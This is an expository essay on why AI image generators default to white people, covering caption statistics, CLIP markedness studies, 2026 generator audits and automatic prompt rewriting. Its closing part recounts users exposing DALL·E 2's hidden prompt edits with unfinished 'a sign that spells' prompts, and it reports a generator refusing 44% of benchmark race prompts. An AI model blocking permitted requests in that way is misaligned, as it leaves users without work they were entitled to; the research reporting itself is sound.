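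Gamez-Djokic and Waytz propose two explanations for why people associate faceless AI with whiteness. The first, which is close to Dyer's, is that whiteness is an unstated default in Western cultures and that people also associate it with intelligence and technical skill. The second is that people think about who writes the software, who uses it and whose data it learned from. The second explanation doesn't require a prototype, since someone could associate AI with whiteness just because they believe most programmers are white. Participants in Japan and India also tended to make this association, which fits either explanation.

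They also found that participants gave less intellectually demanding work to a system described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to an identical system described as trained on white people's data. The difference was in the same direction when the second description left out race. It is uncertain how far such findings apply to ordinary life. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* reports that researchers disagree about whether the racial biases people show towards robots in experiments persist in real encounters.

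### Whose looks set the standard

The aesthetic norm concerns how people look once they are in the picture, so the test must hold the numbers and the captions fixed. In the catalogue, one would compare how much detail each model's face keeps in its brightest and darkest areas. One would also check how the crew responds when the photographer sets the lights for the darkest model. If they regard that as a special adjustment, but the usual arrangement as just "the lighting", then pale skin is still the norm.

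Standards of beauty need a separate test. A retouching filter that lightens every face and narrows every nose moves all its users towards the features of one group. The norm would be gone if making a face "more attractive" no longer moved it towards any one group's features, and if the usual methods of photographers and generators rendered every group's skin equally well.

### Which mix should a generator draw?

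People disagree about what mix of faces an image generator should draw for a neutral prompt, one that names no race, gender, age or place. The choice of target mix can reverse the conclusion drawn from counting the faces, even though counting seems easier than any of the above.

The lopsided firefighter generator produces an 80–10–6–4 mix, while an even one would draw 25% of each group. If the target is equal shares, the even generator scores 0 (no bias) on Zaleska and colleagues' measure, and the lopsided one scores 0.64. If the target is instead the population of the newspaper's town, which is 95% white, 3% Black and 1% each of the other two groups, the lopsided generator scores 0.18 and the even one 0.81.

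The case for equal shares is that a neutral prompt gives no reason to expect one group over another, so none should get more pictures. Equal shares also need no census data, and they are the only target that leaves no statistical default, since under any other mix some group appears most often. But each group's share depends on how many groups are listed. White people get 25% of the pictures with four labels and 14% with the seven labels that some face classifiers use.

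Matching the world's population avoids this problem. "A person" means any human being, so every living person could have the same chance of resembling the one in the picture, and splitting a label in two wouldn't change anyone's chances. Close to 60% of the world's people live in Asia and nearly a fifth in Africa, while Europe and Northern America together have about 14%. A generator that followed these figures would mostly draw Asian people, who would become the new statistical default. Small peoples would rarely appear. Māori, for example, would be in fewer than one picture in 5,000.

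Others would match the local population. A hospital in Leeds that wants a picture of "a patient" for a leaflet presumably wants someone who could plausibly be a patient there, and the developer can check the pictures against a census. But under this target white people remain the statistical default wherever they are the majority, which is the situation most critics object to. The developer also has to decide whether "local" means the city or the country, and some countries, including France, don't ask about race in their census.

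Models contain some information about local populations, but not enough to rely on. Wolfe and Caliskan tested which portraits CLIP and two similar models matched most closely with "someone who lives in" each US state. CLIP's results accounted for 74% of the variation in the census figures, compared with 54% and 33% for the other two, which were trained on fewer images. But the models tended to overestimate how many Black, Asian or Latino people lived in a state.

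The last candidate is the user's own context. A Nigerian student in Seoul who is making a flyer for a Nigerian church doesn't want the Korean faces that a default based on the local population would produce. Urman and colleagues say that a system should produce different outputs for different cultural contexts, and the experiment with North America and the world suggests that people's own idea of a typical member also shifts with context. The generator can use what the student has told it, such as that the flyer is for a Nigerian church. But if it has to guess her race from her name or her spelling, it is stereotyping her to avoid stereotyping the people in the picture, and it may end up showing every user mostly people like themselves.

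Context is the best guide when the user supplies it. For a prompt without context, the world's population is in principle a better standard than equal shares, because it doesn't depend on how anyone draws up the list of races. But equal shares are much easier to measure, since nobody has a reliable count of the world's people by how a classifier would label their faces.

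## How captions teach a model that an unnamed person is white

The naming rate, the share of a group's captions that mention race, also affects which faces a generator draws. If caption writers mention race mostly for people who aren't white, white people will make up a larger share of the pictures whose captions don't mention race than of the pictures overall. A model trained on these pictures and captions will learn that "a person" is usually white.

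### A hundred captioned pictures

In this invented example, a hundred training pictures show one person each, and viewers would call 60 of those people white. The captions state the race of 2% of the white people and 40% of the others.

| | Pictures | Captions that name race | Captions that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 1.2 | 58.8 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

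Of every 100 pictures, 60 show a white person. Among the 82.8 whose captions name no race, 58.8 do, or 71%. A generator that learned these pairs perfectly would draw a white person 71% of the time when the prompt named no race. Guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence, would tend to raise that share.

In general, if w is the white share of the pictures, a is the white naming rate and b is everyone else's:

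white share of unnamed captions = w(1 − a) ÷ [w(1 − a) + (1 − w)(1 − b)]

When a and b are equal, they cancel and leave w, so naming both groups equally often would lower the 71% to 60%. Making both groups' pictures count equally in training would also lower it, but most of the people whose captions don't name their group would still be white.

The effect is large only if captions name the race of non-white people fairly often. Suppose captions named race for 0.02% of white people and 0.4% of non-white people. The second rate would still be twenty times the first, but white people would make up 60.1% of the people whose race isn't named, almost the same as their share of all the pictures.

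### What people write

People describing a picture leave out what they expect readers to assume. Someone captioning a bowl of bananas rarely says they are yellow. In 2016, Ishan Misra and colleagues called this "human reporting bias" and built a classifier that estimated separately whether something was in a picture and whether a person would mention it. An ordinary image generator doesn't estimate these two things separately.

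Crowdworkers describing photographs of babies also mentioned race less often when the baby was white, according to *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016). Flickr30K contains more than 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions by crowdworkers. Van Miltenburg sorted all 697 pictures that had the word "baby" in a description and found 504 white babies, 66 Asian babies and 36 Black babies. At least one description mentioned race or skin colour for 5 of the white babies (about 1%), 3 of the Asian babies (about 5%) and 4 of the Black babies (about 11%). In the pictures where race came up, only one of the five describers mentioned it for each white baby, compared with an average of three for the Asian babies.

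Those percentages come from twelve photographs, and some of the descriptions in the Asian group marked the mother instead of the baby. Van Miltenburg suggests that the describers were marking what they didn't expect, but he grants that a single adjective proves little, since a describer who writes "a girls basketball game" may just be trying to help.

A larger study found the same imbalance at much lower rates. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, examined COCO, another widely used set of photographs with five human captions each. Crowdworkers rated the skin of 28,315 people in the pictures on a six-point scale. They put 61.0% in the lighter half and 8.1% in the darker half, and were unsure or disagreed about the rest. The researchers then searched the captions for racial words, and read the ones containing "white" or "black"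 to see whether the word referred to a person. Captions named race for 0.03% of people who appeared to be white and 0.54% of those who appeared to be Black. (The captions and the rated pictures come from two different parts of COCO, so these rates assume that both parts show the same mix of people.)

Of the COCO captions that called someone white, 26.9% also mentioned someone of another race, as in "the white woman and Black woman". Captioners seem to find whiteness worth mentioning when the picture also shows someone of another race.

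The COCO rates differ by a factor of 18, but they are too low for the captions' wording to have much effect. Of the people whom crowdworkers could classify as lighter- or darker-skinned, 88.3% were lighter-skinned. Putting COCO's naming rates into the formula raises that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A model trained only on COCO would learn that an unnamed person is white almost entirely because most people in the pictures are white.

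But image generators learn mostly from pictures on the web, where captions have other purposes. Stock photo sellers have a reason to write "Asian businesswoman" because customers search for those words. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. To train their classifier, they searched the captions for words connected with seven racial or ethnic groups and drew a million pictures for each group. The search words included country names, so the search doesn't give a naming rate, but it suggests that such words are common in web captions. The team shares its racial labels on request, so someone could calculate the naming rate for the whole collection.

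The classifier marked about 28% of the people as white, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half of the people had no cue to race that it could use, so white people were the majority of those it labelled by race. The 60% in the invented example is therefore plausible for a web dataset. Human labellers didn't agree especially well with each other, and the classifier agreed with them slightly less well.

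The pictures captioned with a word determine, to a large extent, the gender of the people a model draws for it. Girrbach and colleagues took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and worked out how often the pictures captioned with each word showed women. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion draw up to 100 usable pictures for each word. The share of women in the training pictures accounted for about 64% of the variation in the share of women drawn. The same analysis was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared beside people who weren't white, so researchers still have to infer that captions affect race in the same way.

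### Choosing between "person" and "white person"

CLIP offers indirect evidence about race, because it learned to match pictures with captions from the web. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested CLIP with 86,744 photographs from FairFace, a dataset with similar numbers of faces from seven racial or ethnic groups. For each face, they compared the score of "a photo of a person" with the scores of seven captions such as "a photo of a Black person". They counted the face as unmarked if "a photo of a person" scored higher than all seven.

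The plain caption scored highest for 47.9% of white faces, compared with just under 17% of Middle Eastern faces and at most 5.0% of Black, Latino, Indian, East Asian or Southeast Asian faces. The share also varied with age, reaching 70.7% for white men over 70, but it stayed below 15% for Black women at every age.

The test can't show whether white looks like the unmarked category because captions name it less often or because the pictures include more white people. In theory, CLIP-style training pushes the score for a caption and a picture towards how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. In the invented example, a white face is 1.4 times as likely to appear among pictures captioned "white person" as among those captioned "person" (1 ÷ 0.71). If everyone else shared one racial label, one of their faces would be about 3.5 times as likely to appear under that label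 as under "person" (1 ÷ 0.29). A perfect model would choose the racial label in both cases, but a real model's errors will reverse the smaller lead much more often.

With equal naming rates, the two leads would be 1.7 and 2.5. White faces would still get the plain caption more often because more of the training pictures show white people. Wolfe and Caliskan balanced the number of faces in the test, but they couldn't do the same for CLIP's training pictures, which OpenAI hasn't released.

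Wolfe and Caliskan also measured how similar CLIP's embeddings of faces were within each group, on a scale where 1 means identical. White faces averaged 0.573, Black faces 0.604, and East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces about 0.62. The researchers infer that CLIP's embeddings reflect race less when the face is white. The result recalls Dyer's contrast between individuals and types. But a model trained on more white faces might distinguish them better regardless of the captions.

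The markedness result has also appeared with other faces. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports a simpler test on CLIP, comparing the plain caption with one naming the face's group. In three sets of faces, the plain caption scored higher than "a photo of a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces. In two of those sets, one of them synthetic, it scored higher significantly less often for the other groups. The variation between sets suggests that the result depends a good deal on the choice of images.

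Evidence from models other than CLIP is thinner. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of CLIP and a later model, BLIP-2. One test compared different phrases for the same group and checked whether those a model associated most closely with the group's faces also retrieved the most pictures of that group. In BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for phrases meaning Black women and 0.53 for phrases meaning white women. Ghate and colleagues suggest that captions usually call white women just "women", so the training data contains few examples of the longer phrase. This explanation fits the mechanism, but they offered it for a pattern they hadn't set out to test, and the comparison doesn't involve the word "person". *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (February 2026), an audit of image generators from Google and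 OpenAI, still relied on the 2022 work with CLIP for its account of markedness.

### A face that changes in steps

In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) studied how CLIP labels a face as it gradually turns into another. They started with the Chicago Face Database, portraits of 597 American volunteers who stated their own race. They then used an image generator to produce the faces in between in steps of 5%, which gave 21 images per series. They made a thousand series for each of six pairings, which matched Black, Asian and Latino men and women with white people of the same sex. For every image, they recorded how well CLIP matched it to the labels "person", "white person" and the label of the other group.

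In the Black-to-white male series, the average score for "Black" fell as the faces became whiter, but the score for "white" hardly changed and was nearly the same as the score for "person" throughout. Across the six pairings, the correlation between the "white" and "person" scores was 0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 between "person" and the other racial labels.

CLIP thus seems to detect how Black a face looks but not how white it looks. At the halfway point, it preferred the minority label to "white" for 89.1% of the Asian–white women, 75.8% of the Latina–white women and 69.7% of the Black–white women. Wolfe and colleagues compare this to the "one-drop rule", under which Americans classed anyone with a known Black ancestor as Black. Among the men, however, CLIP preferred the minority label for 53.8% of the Black–white faces but slightly favoured "white" for the Asian–white and Latino–white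 faces.

A flat score for "white" would be expected if captions seldom say "white person", since the model would have few examples of the phrase to learn from. But "white" is also an ordinary colour word, and the score might have stayed steady because the database's photographs all have a white background. An earlier test by CLIP's developers, which Wolfe and colleagues cite, makes the background a less likely explanation. When CLIP chose among racial labels for the everyday photographs in FairFace, it labelled only 58.3% of the white faces "white", but matched the dataset's label for 91.3% of the others.

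Both 2022 studies used a single version of CLIP and a single phrasing, "a photo of a … person". The version was a sensible choice because it made up more than 98% of CLIP downloads from a popular software library at the time. Nobody appears to have repeated the morphing study on a newer model. Even a repeat would only show how a model matches faces with words, and an image network learns separately what to draw.

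### When a model writes the captions

Since most developers now use machine-written captions, the habits of captioning models may matter more than those of crowdworkers or stock photographers.

A captioning model doesn't necessarily copy the people who wrote its training captions. Zhao and colleagues trained six models on COCO, and five never used a racial word. Rarity alone can't explain this. One of the five never wrote "Japanese", which occurs 69 times in the training captions, but it wrote "soaked", which occurs only 61 times, in six of its own. The sixth model used racial or cultural words in 14 captions. No human describer had used any for ten of those pictures, and some of the model's words were plainly wrong. For example, it called one group of people "indians" for no visible reason.

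BLIP, a model released in 2022, learned from COCO and also from more than 100 million web pictures. In their study of how AI models treat the category "American", Wolfe and Caliskan had it caption the portraits in the Chicago Face Database. BLIP never mentioned race for a white person. It mentioned race for between 12.8% and 36.7% of the Asian people and between 2.0% and 18.3% of the Black people. The rates varied with a setting that controls how freely the model chooses its words, and on more cautious settings nearly every caption resembled "a photo of a man wearing a grey shirt". For Latino people, it mentioned race only when it mistook them for Asian or Black. (The same study found that an image generator guided by CLIP lightened people's skin.)

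BLIP's highest naming rate for Asian faces is close to the 40% in the invented example and far above any rate in the human captions. The portraits probably inflate it, since everyone wears the same grey T-shirt against the same background, which leaves less to mention besides the face than in a photograph of a street market. Still, BLIP shows that a model can have a naming rate of zero for white people and a substantial one for others, as the mechanism requires. Its developers trained it partly on captions written by a model, so a pattern like this can pass from one model's output into another's training data.

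Nobody seems to have published comparable naming rates for the captioning models that developers use in 2026, which are far more capable than BLIP and write much longer descriptions. In one of two studies that come near the question, Girrbach and colleagues had InternVL3, a vision-language model from 2025, describe each of the nearly 200 million people they had labelled, then looked for the topics most strongly associated with each group. For white women these included pregnancy, flowers and surfing, and for white men ageing, ice hockey and management. For South Asian men they included cricket, Bollywood and Indian religions, and for Middle Eastern men Islam, weapons and the military. The researchers take the generic topics for white people as confirmation that white people are the default in the collection.

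That reading needs some caution because a topic isn't a racial label. The classifier had also learned each group from pictures whose captions mentioned particular regions, so it may have relied on regional clothes and settings. But the captions suggest how a group could be marked without any word for race. InternVL3 described one man at a podium as wearing "traditional Middle Eastern attire", and a generator could learn the association from that phrase. Counting racial words in long captions may therefore miss much of the marking.

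The other study, *VisBias* (2025), compared how models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro described pictures of different groups. The words that distinguished the descriptions of white people included "pasta", "barrister", "wig" and "blond", but no term for race. This fits the way BLIP's captions leave white people's race unstated. But the list would also lack racial terms if the models never named anyone's race, so it doesn't show by itself that they name race unequally.

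With machine-written captions, a developer can choose how often each race is named by telling the captioning model what to mention. In the invented example, telling it never to name race would lower the white share of captions that don't name race from 71% to 60%, but the generator would then have no captions to teach it what "a Black firefighter" looks like. If the captioning model named everyone's race, including white people's, the generator could learn all the labels equally well, but it would never see a caption like "a person", and its training wouldn't determine whom to draw for that prompt.

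## What generators produce when no race is named

Researchers have counted faces to test whether generators draw mostly white people when a prompt names no race. The first large audits date from 2022 and 2023. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that prompts about jobs and character traits produced racial and gender stereotypes even when they mentioned neither race nor gender. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues tested about 150 occupations and got mostly white people and mostly men. Sourojit Ghosh and Aylin Caliskan asked Stable Diffusion for "a person" and found that the results most resembled light-skinned men from Western countries. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and auditors now label far more pictures.

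### Labelling race and skin tone

Racial labels usually come from a classifier. DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, labels each face as white, Black, Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern or Latino. Its developers trained it mostly on photographs of real people, so it may mislabel generated faces. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead told Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's vision-language model, to label each picture with exactly one of white, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or other.

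To check those answers, two members of the team labelled 300 of the pictures themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two people's labels had a kappa of 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with the model's. Agreement was lowest on who looked Hispanic, where a version of kappa covering all three labellers was only 0.463. Most of those disagreements were over whether a face was Hispanic or white, and the model chose Hispanic more often than the people did. An audit that uses this classifier will therefore tend to report somewhat fewer white faces than human viewers would.

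Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories but requires a scale. A dermatologist devised the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun, and it separates light tones more finely than dark ones. The sociologist Ellis Monk published a ten-tone scale in 2023 to cover dark skin better, but Mucher and colleagues found its neighbouring tones hard to tell apart when they sampled colours from pictures. They used CIELAB instead, which gives every colour a lightness, L*, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and two numbers for how red or green and how yellow or blue it is. A program finds the pixels that show skin and averages their colours.

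Those pixels record the lighting as well as the skin. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, lighting, camera and background can shift a face's measured skin tone by more than one step on Monk's scale. Roberto Balestri, who carried out that audit, corrected for this by treating the brightest part of each background as white and adjusting the whole picture to match. If the wall really is cream, though, this correction wrongly changes the colour of the face in front of it. It also can't remove make-up, so blush on a cheek is measured as skin. Balestri left the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips out of the measurement.

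### 3,200 pictures of nobody in particular

In late January 2026, Balestri tested two commercial generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (better known as Nano Banana). His four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". He ran every prompt 400 times on each generator and used DeepFace to label the faces.

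| | Nano Banana | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 1.4% | 0% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

Balestri reports no human check of DeepFace's racial labels, and they fit his skin-tone figures badly. DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT Image 1.5's 1,600 faces Black, but only four of the 1,600 fell in Fitzpatrick type IV or darker. Conversely, it labelled none of Nano Banana's faces Black or Indian, yet about 33 fell in the two darkest types. Either DeepFace or the colour correction got many of these faces wrong.

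The 96.9% figure for GPT Image 1.5 looks fairly reliable, because about nine in ten of its faces had skin in the two lightest types. Nano Banana's figure is less reliable, because when the prompt was "a person", 71% of its faces had skin of type III or IV. Those types include many people viewers would call Latino or Middle Eastern and many they would call white.

DeepFace doesn't label everyone white, however. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) ran it on 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations from four versions of Stable Diffusion, and it labelled 59.1% of them white. DeepFace would have to have mislabelled hundreds of Nano Banana's faces as white for that model's true white share to be so low.

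### Why gender differed and race didn't

The two companies' generators had nearly opposite gender defaults but the same racial default. Balestri speculates that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its training data, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to what it learned from the web. Nothing in the pictures confirms this, but if he is right, Google corrected for gender but not for race.

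Gender depended heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" but only 27.5% of the time for "someone". The racial mix stayed much the same across all four prompts.

A simpler explanation doesn't depend on a decision by either company. Guidance can push a generator towards its most likely kind of picture, and so can training that rewards pictures people like. Suppose this raises each group's share to the fourth power and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A white share of 71%, as in the invented example of the hundred captioned pictures, becomes 97% (0.71⁴ ÷ (0.71⁴ + 0.29⁴)). By the same calculation, a 60% share of women becomes 84%, and a 40% share becomes 16%.

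On this account, a modest difference between two companies' data, or between two words in a prompt, can reverse the gender default. The racial default would not change because white people have such a large lead in the data. The account would also explain how the white share could reach 96% when white people are a much smaller majority in the web collections that researchers have been able to examine. Nobody has tested the idea on these two generators, and the fourth power is only an illustration. Two American companies are also a small sample. Their generators may have similar racial defaults because the companies used similar training pictures, have similar ideas of what makes a picture attractive, or both.

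### Does an API show the bare model?

Balestri used both generators through APIs, which other companies' software uses to send requests, rather than through ChatGPT or the Gemini app. An app may rewrite a prompt before the image model receives it, so one might expect API results to show what the model does by itself.

Using an API doesn't guarantee that a prompt reaches the model unaltered, because the company can still process it on its own servers. Balestri doesn't report whether Google or OpenAI did so. Prompts can also be altered in downloaded models. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied open generators such as Qwen-Image that have a built-in language model with standing instructions (a "system prompt") on how to interpret each request. When they removed those instructions, the embeddings of jobs such as "a botanist" became less strongly associated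 with either gender. They also used the language model to turn its internal version of the prompt back into text, which contained far fewer demographic words without the instructions. Most of this evidence concerns gender, but system prompts could affect race in the same way.

Some of a product's behaviour around race is the same inside and outside its app. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that Nano Banana 2, a later Google model, returned no image for 44.0% of the benchmark's prompts about race, such as one asking for "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook". When the researchers tried such prompts in the interactive version, it often replied with text there too. Refusals like these also distort an audit, because it can only count the images a model returns.

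Balestri's figures describe what a business got in January 2026 when it built either generator into its own product. If Google or OpenAI revised his prompts, the revisions did not noticeably increase racial diversity in the images. People who typed "a person" into ChatGPT that month may have seen a different racial mix.

### Jobs, places and surnames

A prompt can include cues to race without naming it. Mucher and colleagues wrote 150 such prompts: 50 with a job, 50 with a place and 50 with a surname, as in "A person with the last name Charles". They took the idea from US discrimination law, where evidence of racial bias can include a lender's treatment of a neighbourhood. To make the faces easier to label, they also specified a plain ID-style photograph of one person in every prompt. They generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of three models, or 15,000 per model.

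For each prompt they compared the racial mix of the pictures with US census figures for that job, place or surname. They don't claim that a generator ought to match the census, only that it gives a fixed point to measure from. Their measure is total variation distance:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share in the pictures − share in the census|

The result is the fraction of pictures that would need a different label for the two mixes to match. The imaginary firefighter generator's 80–10–6–4 mix is 0.55 away from equal shares, so 55 of its hundred pictures would have to change. Chance adds a little to every score, so even a generator that followed the overall US mix perfectly would average about 0.06 on a hundred pictures.

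| | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, all prompts | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |
| Distance, jobs | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Distance, places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Distance, surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| Average L* of faces labelled Black | 48.0 | 50.1 | 31.5 |

Flux Schnell, from the German company Black Forest Labs, and Google's Imagen 4 Fast both generated too many white people by this standard. Imagen 4 Fast overshot by 20% on the job prompts. All three models generated too few Black people, and Imagen 4 Fast generated the fewest, with 172 in 15,000 pictures. For every prompt where the census share of Black people was above 5%, Imagen 4 Fast's share was lower. The gaps were widest for places and surnames that are more than 40% Black, such as Baltimore.

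Surnames closely tied to one national origin gave much better matches. For Schmidt, Chen and Kim, every model's distance was below 0.1. So the models do respond to cues about ancestry, but "Charles" didn't work as one, even though a high proportion of Americans with that surname are Black. This is probably because the name doesn't sound foreign to Americans, so captions that include it may give little indication of race.

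The average face labelled Black was far darker in Stable Diffusion's pictures than in the other two models', as the last row of the table shows. Imagen 4 Fast produced the lightest and most uniform skin tones overall, and its Asian and Hispanic faces were lighter than the other models'. Mucher and colleagues also tested whether Flux Schnell gave Black people lighter skin in better-paid jobs and found no statistically significant relationship.

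They then measured how much the faces within each group resembled one another, using embeddings from a face-recognition network to compare the average similarity of two faces from the same group with that of two faces from different groups. In all three models, faces labelled Black were more alike than those of other groups by this measure. In two of the models, however, pictures with Asian faces were more alike in overall style and composition than in the faces themselves.

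As with CLIP's embeddings, this recalls Dyer's distinction between individuals and types, but it may only mean that the network was trained on fewer dark faces. Also, if most of a model's Black faces come from a few prompts, they will share whatever those prompts have in common. The most striking result comes from Imagen 4 Fast, whose darkest faces had an average similarity of 0.405, against 0.183 for the next band of skin tones. It is also the weakest evidence, because there were only 40 of those faces.

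### A generator that drew fewer white people

For many of the prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew a smaller share of white people than the census figures show. It drew more Asian people instead, including for "a CEO" and "an actor", though too few for "a nail technician". The classifier's tendency to label white faces as Hispanic can't explain the shortage of white people, because the model also drew too few Hispanic people.

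A generator could under-represent white people and still draw them more often than any other group. In a job where 75% of workers are white, for example, drawing white people half the time would under-represent them by 25 points. The prompts also all named a job, a place or a surname, so we can't tell from them whom the model draws for just "a person". Mucher and colleagues say that the model's mix looked more like the world's population. That is far from 96% white, and it counts against the view that any generator trained on pictures from the web must draw too many white people.

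They don't identify a cause. The company's earlier models instead produced mostly white people. In Gupta and Brown's test, the white share rose slightly over four versions, from 56.7% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62.0% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones because they come from a different classifier and different prompts, but something seems to have changed between version 3 and version 3.5 Large Turbo.

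The model that drew fewer white people had the widest range of skin tones of the three, but its faces were also the most alike. Mucher and colleagues print its pictures of "a person from Oakland" and "a person from Queens", and the network scored the two faces 0.838 for similarity, where 1 means identical.

### What speeding up a model does

All three models in that audit are the fast, low-compute versions in their families. Developers often make such a version by training a copy to produce in one to four steps what the original produces in about thirty. Each picture may still look fine and match its prompt even if the racial mix across pictures has changed.

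Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, compared 14 pairs of slow and fast models by sending both models in each pair the same prompts and calculating the total variation distance between the results. Two batches from a single model also differ by chance, so they subtracted the distance expected between two batches from the slow model. In their main test, which looked at the colours of objects such as cars and umbrellas, the adjusted distance ranged from 0.054 to 0.303.

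A smaller test compared skin tone in pictures of 32 occupations, with 64 pictures each, across three fast versions of the Stable Diffusion model SDXL. The adjusted distance was 0.111 for Turbo, so roughly one picture in nine would need a different skin-tone label to restore the original mix. It was 0.038 for LCM and 0.016 for Lightning, where the margin of error included zero. A vision-language model assigned the labels, and the study's human checks covered colours and backgrounds but not skin tone.

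Yin and colleagues don't report whether skin became lighter or darker. Their colour tests suggest that either could happen, since Turbo produced fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones than the original, while the fast version of FLUX did the reverse. A company that switches to a faster model to cut its computing bill could therefore unintentionally change who appears in its users' pictures.

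The unusual mix from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo might have arisen in the same way, but SDXL Turbo is a different model, so its result doesn't establish whether it did. Running Mucher and colleagues' prompts on the slower Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large could show this.

### Later models and other languages

Nobody appears to have repeated Balestri's four prompts on the generators that Google and OpenAI released later in 2026. The nearest substitute is *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, in which Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's older Imagen 4. They wrote 25 prompts based on lecture topics from university courses, such as "Create a picture of a software engineer debugging a project", and generated ten pictures per prompt with each model. Two people had to agree on every label.

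Of the pictures that showed one person, 84% of GPT Image 2's and 95% of Imagen 4's showed someone with light skin. These figures can't be compared directly with Balestri's 96%, because light skin is a broader category than white. It includes many East Asian people, who are common in software engineering.

Nearly all the recent evidence also comes from prompts in English. *BAFIS* (2026), which compared English and German prompts about occupations, reports that every model tested favoured white faces in both languages, and more strongly in German. The stronger skew in German needn't be a separate fault, because a generator that had learned where German is mostly spoken might also produce it.

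Entezami and colleagues found a different pattern when the prompt called for several people, such as an agile team. When GPT Image 2 drew groups, about 91% of the people were in groups with mixed skin tones, compared with 44% for Imagen 4. GPT Image 2 can evidently vary the skin tones of software engineers in a group without any mention of race in the prompt, but an instructor who asks for a single engineer debugging code will almost certainly get one with light skin.

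## Adding demographic words to the prompt

An instructor who wants an image of a Black or Asian engineer can include the word "Black" or "Asian" in the prompt. Some companies have written software that adds such words to users' prompts automatically. This is the easiest way to intervene because the developer doesn't have to retrain the model. OpenAI began doing it in July 2022, about three months after it released DALL·E 2.

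### Four steps

The basic procedure is short:

1. Check whether the prompt asks for a person without giving a race or gender.
2. If it does, draw a term such as "Black" or "female" from a list in which each term has a set probability.
3. Insert the term into the prompt.
4. Send the new prompt to the image model.

Suppose the software changes a share c of the requests, "white" makes up a share t of the racial terms it adds, and the image model draws whatever race the prompt names. If w is the white share that the model produces by itself, then:

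white share the user sees = (1 − c) × w + c × t

For the imaginary firefighter generator, w is 80%. Let t be 15%, roughly the share of the world's people who live in Europe and Northern America. If the software catches 90% of the requests, the white share falls to about 22%. If it catches only half, the white share falls to about 48%.

The first step matters as much as the list of terms, and it is harder to program because prompts often leave information implicit. "A CEO" implies a person without using the word "person", and "the Founding Fathers" doesn't mention race, although the race of those men is known.

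As a side effect of the second step, a character can change race from one picture to the next, because the software draws a new term for each request. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article about such complaints, mentions a user who ran into this while making storyboards in July 2022.

### DALL·E 2 and the unfinished sign

On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced "a new technique" meant to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It would apply when a prompt, such as "firefighter", specified no race or gender. OpenAI didn't explain how the technique worked, but reported that users were "12x more likely" to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

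That ratio is hard to interpret without a starting rate, because the rate could have risen from 8% to 96% or from 1% to 12%. At most about 8% of the answers can have been positive before the change, since no rate can exceed 100%.

Andy Baio, a Twitter user, exposed the method the same day with the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". If the software adds "black" to the end, the image model receives "a sign that spells black" and puts the word on the sign. Offert and Phan report that Baio's pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". He concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to some prompts but not all.

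New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) describes similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. He asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got an image of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the magazine that the company modified "underspecified" prompts, adding a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". Such weights should sometimes add the word "white", but none of the signs in either account had it.

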